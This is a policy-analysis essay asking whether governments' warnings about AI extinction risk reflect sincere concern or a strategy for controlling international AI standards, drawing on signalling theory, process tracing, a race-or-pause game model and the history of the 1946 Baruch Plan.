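# Is government concern about AI existential risk sincere, or a strategy to shape international AI standards?

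## What sincere concern means and why AI standards are worth controlling

Since 2023 several governments have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, or even cause human extinction. The same governments compete to lead the AI industry and to write the technical rules that other countries will follow. Some critics see the warnings as industrial strategy, while defenders see them as a response to evidence. How much other countries should trust the rules that come with the warnings depends partly on which view is right.

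The tone changed abruptly in 2023. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. That month the British government issued a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to regulating AI and treated the technology mainly as a source of growth. Eight weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. On 30 May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission,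 read the statement to the European Parliament in September. In November Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

Official interest then faded. In July 2025 Brookings, an American think tank, reported that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit. It welcomed the change, arguing that more urgent harms needed the money and attention. The subject returned in 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two American steps. In May the Treasury Secretary announced a planned protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models from terrorists, and in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. By the autumn, scholars in Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* were again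 debating the danger and whether regulation could prevent it.

### Extinction, catastrophe and sincerity

An existential risk, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. Politicians blur the two, which makes their motives harder to judge. The GCSP commentary finds four dangers that recur in official documents: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Loss of control is closest to the extinction scenario, and the commentary calls it the most debated of the four. A government that tests whether models can help with pathogens has therefore shown concern about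 catastrophe, but may or may not also fear extinction.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in law, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which a model faces special rules. South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all set this threshold near 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to GCSP.

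A government's concern about AI existential risk is sincere if it would lead the government to act even without any strategic gain. A sincere government may still benefit strategically from a safety policy.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes two cases that illustrate the difference, though it uses them for other purposes. When fire swept through Baltimore early in the twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York but mostly stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a design standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, on the stated grounds that Japanese snow was "different" and imported skis would be unsafe. Without foreign competitors, nobody would have asked for the ski standard, but Baltimore would still have needed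 hoses that fit.

### Many officials, several motives

Most cases are less clear than that of skis, partly because people within a government have different motives. In *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison showed how foreign policy can result from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things. AI policy can be analyzed the same way. For example, several parts of a government might support a public institute to test advanced models, each for a different reason. A scientific adviser might fear losing control of the technology, while a security agency might want early sight of new cyber weapons. The trade ministry might hope that foreigners will adopt tests devised at home, and the head of government might want something to announce at a summit.

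*中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are the AI standards led by China being used overseas?"), a 2026 article in People's Daily Overseas Edition, gives a real example of Chinese officials and experts citing both safety and trade when they discuss AI standards. Sun Wei, of the national market regulator, focused on the difficulties Chinese firms face with certification and trade abroad. Fan Kefeng, of a standards institute for the electronics industry, justified a data quality standard on the grounds that it concerns the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems. Jia Yijun, an expert at the same institute, said that a guideline on the risks of generative AI both turns risk controls into practical instructions and helps the domestic industry expand internationally.

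Six motives recur in the wider debate. Officials may believe the risk is real. They may want industrial advantage through rules that suit their own companies. They may be thinking of national security, since a state that fears what terrorists could do with a model usually also fears a rival having a better one. They may want diplomatic status. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China gaining ground in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods in AI governance. Domestic politics also gives leaders a reason to appear in control of a technology that worries voters. Finally, AI companies may have planted the concern to serve their own interests, an accusation known as regulatory capture.

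None of these excludes the others, so it is more useful to ask what a government would still do if the strategic gain disappeared than to ask whether it is sincere or strategic. Answering the first question requires knowing what the gain is, and much of it lies in shaping AI standards.

### Who writes the standards

An international standard, in the strict sense, is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) use this definition, which comes from the standards bodies, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* A wider definition fits the politics of AI better. It covers technical specifications, testing methods and model rules that several countries adopt or refer to.

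Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced about 80 percent of all international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote. Their members are national standards bodies, each with one vote at the final stages, and most of the experts who draft the standards come from industry. A joint ISO/IEC subcommittee has worked on AI since 2018.

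*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI committee of Europe's regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, can adopt ISO/IEC texts directly. These bodies' standards can carry unusual legal weight because a company that follows one may be presumed to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an ISO/IEC standard without that citation confers no such presumption, even if companies can obtain certificates for it.

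In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance and in 2024 published a plan for global engagement on AI standards. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, are newer. Roberts and Ziosi observe that the institutes' guidance and benchmarks often work much like formal standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument that the institutes could write standards faster than ISO and IEC, although other countries might see them as less legitimate.

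Most formal AI standards have little to do with extinction. China says it has led 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover common foundations such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing. The risk guideline that Jia described addresses deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. International bodies have also focused on other issues. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) found that ISO concentrated on market efficiency and the engineers' association IEEE on ethics, and that the leading AI laboratories were absent from both efforts. After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the technical frontier to more agile partners.

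This narrows the suspicion considerably. A government has little need to warn of human extinction to promote a standard for water management. If such warnings do increase a government's influence, they more likely do so over the tests for dangerous capabilities, compute thresholds and model rules that safety institutes and legislatures write.

### What the winner gains

Suppose countries A and B regulate the same product differently. A common standard would be worth *b* to each of them, for instance because exporters would no longer have to pass two sets of tests. But a country that gives up its old practice pays an adjustment cost *c*, because engineers have to redesign products, firms have to retrain staff, and regulators have to rewrite rules. In each cell below, A's gain comes first.

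| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | *b*, *b* − *c* | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | −*c*, −*c* | *b* − *c*, *b* |

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the country whose practice becomes the common standard gains 10 and the other gains 6. Both do better than they would with separate standards, and neither would leave the common one. But they can still fight over which of them loses the 4.

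Game theorists call this situation the Battle of the Sexes. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe 2003) builds on it, as did earlier work. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied radio, satellites and telephone networks and found that governments mostly saw the benefits of cooperation but disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which one country can gain only if another loses. Krasner explained the results by the interests and relative power of the states involved.

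Mattli and Büthe accept the conflict but doubt that power alone decides it. They argue that much also depends on how well a country's domestic institutions fit the international ones. European countries usually have a single national standards body, structured much like ISO, which passes information down to firms and carries one agreed position up. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies. Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in five industries in 2001 and 2002. Although the two economies were about equally powerful, 93 percent of European respondents but only 52 percent of Americans agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level. Firms on both sides rated early involvement as the main reason for success. ISO procedure helps explain this, because a committee does not reopen settled points unless members reject the whole draft. The survey is old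 and covered goods such as chemicals and steel, so its percentages are weak evidence about AI, but early involvement probably matters there too.

ISO and IEC can also overrule an objection made without a technical reason. A delegate who wants to protect a national industry and one who fears the technology must therefore both find technical arguments. Their statements in the record of a standards meeting will often use the same kind of language.

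The table implies that a pretext is hard to expose, because the adjustment cost is real whether or not a government believes in the danger. A frightened government and an indifferent one will both prefer a standard close to their own practice, so promoting one's own tests abroad is weak evidence of bad faith. A government would reveal more about its motives if it accepted a rival's test because that test was better, and paid the cost of switching.

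Control over standards can also improve market access. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that firms that can show conformity with recognised standards enter foreign markets more easily and avoid duplicate compliance costs. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese rules to lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs for American firms. Fan, the Chinese standards official, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had already adopted the Chinese-led data-quality standard as a reference for assessing compliance. That would be a commercial success, though a technical reference carries much less weight than a citation in the Official Journal.

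Trade law can then make a voluntary standard nearly obligatory. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows an international standard and serves one of the aims the agreement lists, such as protecting human health or safety, is also presumed, subject to rebuttal, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that gets its own practice into an international standard and then follows that standard in a regulation justified on safety grounds therefore has a strong legal position, whatever its motive.

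It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Cihon points out that the agreement covers products and their related processes but not fundamental research, and that scholars disagree over whether it covers purely digital goods. When he wrote, few disputes under the agreement had succeeded. Governments can also spread a standard without relying on the WTO, for example by writing it into domestic law or requiring their suppliers to follow it.

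### Pretext, alarm or a contest over definitions

Those who call the warnings a pretext can point to all these gains. Wong and Fedasiuk make a version of this case against China, arguing that its rules have so far treated model safety chiefly as a matter of regime security, and that Beijing benefits diplomatically even if its engagement is more for show than substantive. Western governments face the same suspicion because their talk of frontier models puts a few companies, most of them American, at the centre of any solution. But benefiting from the warnings doesn't prove that the benefit was the motive. Those who see a pretext also have to explain why Western policymakers let the subject drop in 2025, when the standards were still unwritten and they could still have gained an advantage.

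Those who think the concern is sincere point to agreement between rivals. If one country had invented the danger, its competitors would have good reason to reject it, yet the GCSP commentary finds China, the United States, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates converging on the same short list of risks. This is good evidence that no single country invented the concern about catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the agreement is firmest on weapons and cyberattacks. Rivals can also endorse the same list because it serves each one's own purposes.

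A third position holds that world powers now compete over how to define the risk. A security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues this in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), which originated with China Daily. The scholar argues that nuclear weapons have measurable effects, but nobody can prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, so each power promotes the definition that suits it. In this account, the United States speaks of existential risk from frontier models, which makes its companies both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe speaks of ethics and trustworthy AI, where it has regulatory experience to export. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

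*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives some support to the idea that definitions steer policy. It compares manifestos by a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants faster AI development, and an institute concerned with present harms, and finds that each story made some policies look natural and obscured others. The paper examines one text from each camp and no government documents, so it cannot show what officials believe. The Tsinghua scholar does not claim to know that either, and advises policymakers to look for the "genuine concerns and legitimate interests" behind other countries' positions. An official can hold a definition both because it is useful and because it seems true.

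## How to test a government's motives from the outside

Nobody outside a government can observe what its leaders believe about AI. Diplomats face the same problem when a rival threatens war or promises peace, and scholars of international relations have studied which of a rival's statements and actions are credible. Other social scientists have developed ways to infer the reasons for a decision from documents and the order of events. Both approaches can be used to study official warnings about AI.

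### Cheap talk

On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, and Russia then went to war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses this episode to show why even a true warning can fail. In his model, state A decides how much to take from state B without knowing whether B would fight. B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A took less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, including a B that would never fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and ignores it. Such statements are called cheap talk, and a speaker who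 is unconcerned can make them as easily as one who is concerned.

If governments could gain influence over AI standards by warning that AI may cause extinction, a government that wasn't concerned would issue the warning too. Outsiders then couldn't use the warning to tell a concerned government from an unconcerned one, though the warning could still be true.

There are exceptions. Fearon himself allows that states which deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) gives threatened states more options than fighting or backing down, such as finding new allies or building arms. Trager shows that an adversary's cheap talk can then change beliefs about the adversary's intentions. In another of Trager's models, two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of concessions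 there, which makes its claim about the other more believable. By analogy, a government would be more convincing about extinction if it also named something it would give up, such as the choice of testing standard.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this kind of honesty is harder to achieve when a state wants to show that its goals are compatible with other states' goals. A hostile state then has a strong incentive to hide its priorities. Governments that present AI as a danger to all humanity are in roughly this position, because they are asking rivals to see them as partners.

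### Four ways to make a message costly

A costly signal is an action so burdensome that a government would not take it without the concern it professes. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It uses the scheme in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by whether the burden falls on the sender now or later, and by whether its final size depends on what the sender does next.

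Tying hands means making a promise that harms a government only if the government breaks it. CSET's AI examples include policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Fearon (1997) argues in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by spending money up front. But tying hands works only if an audience punishes broken promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader who broke such a promise. Voters might not punish a government for dropping a pledge on AI testing either.

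Sunk costs are money the government spends now and cannot recover, whatever it does later. CSET lists large investments in testing facilities, as well as licensing and registration requirements for algorithms.

Instalment costs fall due in the future, again whatever the government does. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. For AI, CSET suggests long-term verification and systems that account for the chips in data centres. Governments can often cancel later payments, so a ten-year budget for a safety institute is more convincing in its ninth year than in its first.

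A government incurs reducible costs up front but recovers some of them by following through. Building bomb shelters, for example, makes a later war less damaging, so the shelters are worth more to a government that intends to fight. CSET's examples include investment in interpretable AI models and commitments to take part in developing AI investment standards. A reducible cost is informative only if recovering it depends on keeping the promise. The standards example may fail this test, because a government that helps write standards could recover its costs through market influence whether or not it cares about the risk.

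Quek also tested how people judge these signals. In 2017 he told 1,707 American adults that an unnamed country had threatened war over territory, and varied the type of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost, on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising the cost from 0 to 2 made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. A cost of 10 made it more credible for all four types. The experiment measured whether people believed threats between invented countries, not who was honest. Still, it suggests that modest spending on AI safety would do little to persuade a foreign public.

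### How much an action has to cost

A small model shows which costs are informative. Let *b* be the value that a government places on reducing the risk, *D* the diplomatic prize for being believed, and *c* the cost of a safety measure. Acting yields *b* + *D* − *c*, and not acting yields 0. A concerned government acts if *c* is no greater than its *b* + *D*, and an unconcerned one stays out if *c* is at least as great as its own, smaller, *b* + *D*. The action therefore separates the two types when

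*b*(unconcerned) + *D* ≤ *c* ≤ *b*(concerned) + *D*

Suppose *b* is 1 for the unconcerned government and 10 for the concerned one, and *D* is 4 for both. Costs from 5 to 14 are then informative. If the measure also brings an industrial gain of 6, for instance because foreign competitors find it harder to comply, the informative range becomes 11 to 20. The table gives each government's payoff from acting at three costs.

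| Cost of the measure | Unconcerned, no industrial gain | Concerned, no industrial gain | Unconcerned, gain of 6 | Concerned, gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| 8 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 16 | −11 | −2 | −5 | 4 |

A safety measure that costs a government 8 is good evidence of concern if it brings no industrial gain, because only a concerned government would adopt it. With the gain, an unconcerned government would adopt it too, so the more a measure benefits the government, the weaker the evidence of concern. Yoder likewise writes that a signal's credibility rises with its net cost to a dishonest sender. An observer who knows that a safety law was expensive therefore still has to subtract what the government got in return.

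If acting costs 16 and brings no industrial gain, even the concerned government does nothing. Yoder thinks this is common when states try to reassure others, because the most convincing gestures often leave honest states vulnerable too.

Sometimes no cost can separate the two types. Patell and Guest find this for sunk costs in the case they study, because an aggressive state on the way to overwhelming power gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. The same could happen with AI standards. If an unconcerned government wants to be believed so that it can write rules that favor its own companies, being believed might be worth 15 to it and only 4 to a concerned government. The measure would then have to cost at least 16 to deter the unconcerned government and at most 14 to be acceptable to the concerned one.

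All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *b* for a real cabinet. But the model helps rank measures by how much they reveal.

### Reading the record

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single decision. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what evidence should exist if each were true, and looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests in 1997, and two matter most here.

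A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. If a government says it fears losing control of AI, somebody in that government should at least be studying the problem. Finding nobody would damage the case that the fear is sincere.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis. BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, explains the name with the example of a murder suspect caught holding a recently fired gun. Most murderers are not caught this way, so the absence of a gun weakens the case but doesn't rule it out. A smoking gun for sincerity would be a confidential minute in which ministers accept losses for their own AI companies because they fear a catastrophe. For pretext, it would be a minute that recommends safety language as a way to keep out foreign competitors.

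Van Evera's other two tests are straws in the wind, which shift opinion slightly, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and rule out the others. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. The political scientist James Mahoney adds that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw in the wind if the evidence is seriously in doubt. An anonymous official's account of a private meeting, for example, rarely deserves more weight than that.

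These tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning, which Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out to apply explicitly. The rule is simple:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if sincere ÷ probability if not)

To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose an observer starts with even odds that a government is sincere. The government then signs a declaration about catastrophic risk. A sincere government would sign with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, so the odds rise only to 1.125 to 1. Later the government imposes binding safety rules on its own leading companies, which a sincere government would do with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. That multiplies the odds by four, to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82 percent that the government is sincere.

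If the government never passed the rules, the observer would instead multiply the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, which would lower them to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43 percent. Passing the rules is strong evidence of sincerity, but failing to pass them is only mild evidence against it, because most sincere governments in this example don't pass them either.

The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the government is sincere. That may be wrong, because signing a declaration can create pressure to follow it with a law, even on ministers who never believed it. If this raises the chance that an insincere signatory passes binding rules from 0.1 to 0.2, the final odds of sincerity fall to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent. Counting a speech, a summit and a communiqué from the same week as three separate confirmations is a worse version of the same mistake.

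Missing evidence needs similar care. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators in education, borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: if you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have good evidence that there isn't any. But a researcher who finds no private discussion of extinction in the available cabinet papers has learned little, because most cabinet papers will stay closed for years.

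TASO also repeats their warning against "just so" stories that explain away one anomaly at a time. A critic might predict that a government will never impose binding rules on its own companies. If the government does, the critic might reply that large companies can afford the rules and small ones cannot. This may be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs a new prediction, perhaps that the large companies lobbied for the rules. Defenders who attribute every broken promise to political difficulty also need a new prediction.

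### The six tests

Six questions about a government's record follow from these methods.

| Test | Evidence for sincerity | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The government gives up money, growth or freedom of action | The measure is cheap, or pays for itself through trade or influence |
| Own firms | The rules bind the country's leading AI developers | The burden falls mainly on foreign competitors |
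| Persistence | The policy survives a new leader or a change in competitive position | The policy lapses once it stops being useful |
| Fit | The measure would reduce the risk that officials describe | The measure mainly serves some other purpose |
| Timing | Action follows new evidence of danger | Action follows a new opportunity, with no new evidence |
| Private record | Officials express the same fears in confidence | Confidential papers give different reasons |

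Cost here means net cost, for the reason given above. It includes political costs, such as a fight with a powerful industry or a loss of military freedom. It helps to compare a government's spending on AI safety with its spending on promoting AI.

Testing whether a government restricts its own firms is a special case of the cost test. It is revealing because a government that is unconcerned about the risk and wants industrial advantage has little reason to slow down the companies it hopes will win. The main complication is that those companies may want the rules themselves, which raises the separate question of regulatory capture. Because the first two tests overlap, a law that passes both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

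Persistence matters because governments change. Patell and Guest distinguish a "type shift", when new people take office or existing leaders change their aims, from a "power shift", when the state becomes strong enough to ignore constraints that used to bind it. Yoder's example of a power shift is China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little about China's intentions from its cooperative behaviour, since even a hostile China would have cooperated while it was still growing stronger. Likewise, a country that trails in AI has an obvious interest in limits on the countries ahead of it. If it still favours those limits after catching up, that is much better evidence that its concern is sincere. A type shift is harder to interpret. If a new president scraps a safety policy, that reveals a good deal about the new administration but hardly anything about whether the old one was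 sincere.

It is difficult to judge whether a measure fits a particular motive because one measure can serve several purposes. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, military power, control of trade routes and national identity. Each would imply something different about how China will behave elsewhere. AI policies, such as testing whether models can help people with pathogens, are just as ambiguous. The best evidence comes from details that only one motive can explain. Requiring companies to test models they use only internally makes sense if officials worry about losing control of those models, but would do almost nothing for exports. Trade tribunals make similar judgements when a country defends an import restriction on health grounds.

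The order of events can help distinguish sincere concern from strategy. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* treats it as one of the foundations of process tracing. In AI, however, new evidence of danger and new opportunities often arrive together. The release of ChatGPT made the dangers seem closer and the market larger, so a policy that followed it is consistent with either motive. Timing is more informative when evidence and opportunity arrive separately, for instance when a government tightens its rules after an accident at its own most successful company.

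Private records can provide what Blatter calls "confessions". In 1914, for example, while the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was pretending to go along with British proposals for a peace conference, he told his personal assistant of the danger that Britain and France would commit themselves to Russia. But officials also write private papers with readers in mind. An official who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a danger to the finance ministry, just as a minister may exaggerate it to the public. And people who leak documents choose which ones to leak.

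### When a sincere government looks insincere

A government can fail several of these tests and still be sincere. A country with no leading AI companies has none to restrain. A prime minister without a majority may be unable to pass a law, and a small regulator may not have the engineers to enforce one. Officials who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy, with some wanting licences and others more research. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that signals can be accidental or hard to read. Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* that strong states sometimes hide their strength before a war to gain surprise, so the absence of a costly signal is not clear evidence of weakness. Similarly, a government could say little about an AI danger to avoid revealing what its intelligence services know.

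A government's restraint is also hard to interpret because it may serve the country's own interests. Critics often assume that a self-interested country would race ahead, so any restraint must be either a sacrifice or a trick. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a country might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest alone. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

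In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for maximum safety, but can still win later. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be far greater than 1. Another variable, *σ*, measures uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is low, a small lead or a burst of speed almost settles the race.

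Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, *s* the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. The state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win if both pause, worth 0.5. Racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning to about 82 percent but risks catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9. The second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts the overall chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent and makes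 defeat likely.

Roussel and colleagues call the region below both thresholds "Preemption", because both states race. They call the region above both "Safe Harmony", where both pause, and the region in between "Trust", where each will pause only if it expects the other to. In a fourth case, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. With the same settings, this happens if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and *C* is 2.

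Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. With *W* back at 1 and *σ* raised to 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The conclusion is conditional and comes from a simplified model with two players, one round, and a single value of *C* that both sides share. The model also treats each state as one rational actor, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The 15 percent is their own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues also cite the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes as signs that governments see a rising danger, but critics dispute that official actions are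 evidence of official beliefs.

Even so, in this model, restraint that serves a country's interests can come from real fear, because between equal rivals restraint benefits a country only if *C* is high enough. The exception is a country far ahead, which may pause simply to protect a win it already expects. Racing also does not prove that a government is indifferent to catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all example, a government that considered catastrophe five times as bad as victory was good would still race if it expected its rival to race.

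Signing a treaty would not show whether a government's concern is sincere either. With the same numbers, even a government that cared about catastrophe only because it would lose its prize would prefer a mutual pause, worth 0.5, to a mutual race, worth 0.425. It would sign, and then race in secret if it could. A government that feared catastrophe enough would keep to the pause even if it could cheat, as long as it trusted its rival to keep to it too.

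## Three earlier disputes over motive: atomic energy, ozone and salmon

In three earlier disputes, a government warned of a danger and backed rules that could also have served its own interests. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. In the 1980s it pressed for limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its largest chemical company stood to sell the substitutes. Australia kept out foreign salmon, saying the fish might carry disease. From archives, memoirs and trade rulings, outsiders can now learn far more about the motives in these cases than they can yet learn about the motives behind AI policy, so the cases can be used to check the six tests.

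### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials feared an atomic arms race before the United States had a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, secretly advised the Secretary of War. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, and thought only international agreements could bring security after that. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer turned these ideas into a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb.

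President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch revised the consultants' version and announced it on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once a system of control was working effectively. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order.

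| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | An international authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of dangerous plants | Countries sign a ban on atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them after controls are working, on terms to be agreed | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | The authority's staff have free access | A committee under the Security Council oversees the ban, with no provision for inspections |
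| Violations | No country can veto punishment | Each country punishes violations under its own law, and the veto stays |

If the American process had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have learned where Soviet uranium was. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". If the Soviet process had collapsed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them.

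In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But a government that simply feared a Soviet bomb would have insisted on the same order of steps. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* records that Truman refused to "throw away our gun until we are sure" that other countries could not arm. The order of steps made clear who would bear the risk if the plan failed, but not why the Americans wanted that order.

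The private papers show both motives, sometimes in the same paragraph. Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a top-secret memorandum that a few bombs could kill millions of people, and that the United States was especially vulnerable because its industry was so concentrated. They therefore wanted the country to lead the effort to control atomic weapons, and to act quickly because its advantage would fade. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, advised Baruch against any treaty limiting bomb production until inspection had proved effective, which made sense as a precaution. He also wanted to wait until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies, because the bomb would help in negotiating them. This condition had nothing to do with preventing atomic war, and Baruch left it out of his speech.

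In August Baruch's team met senior officers in New York. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record Admiral Turner pointing out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. He thought it might be dangerous that the public believed it had. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the negotiations to look fair and patient whether or not the Russians would accept, so that the world would support whatever the United States did if they refused. John Hancock, of Baruch's team, ruled out any compromise on the basic principles. But the same people seriously debated whether the world would be safer with no bombs at all, and Turner was willing to open every American industrial plant to inspectors if other countries did the same.

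Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on several historians, conclude that the Acheson-Lilienthal report was written in the sincere belief that its plan could work. Baruch and his associates thought their own version was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a weaker one. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. At the end of the year the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Truman publicly called the vote a tribute to the plan's fairness. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant that nothing came of it.

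Soviet motives were at least as mixed. In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb.

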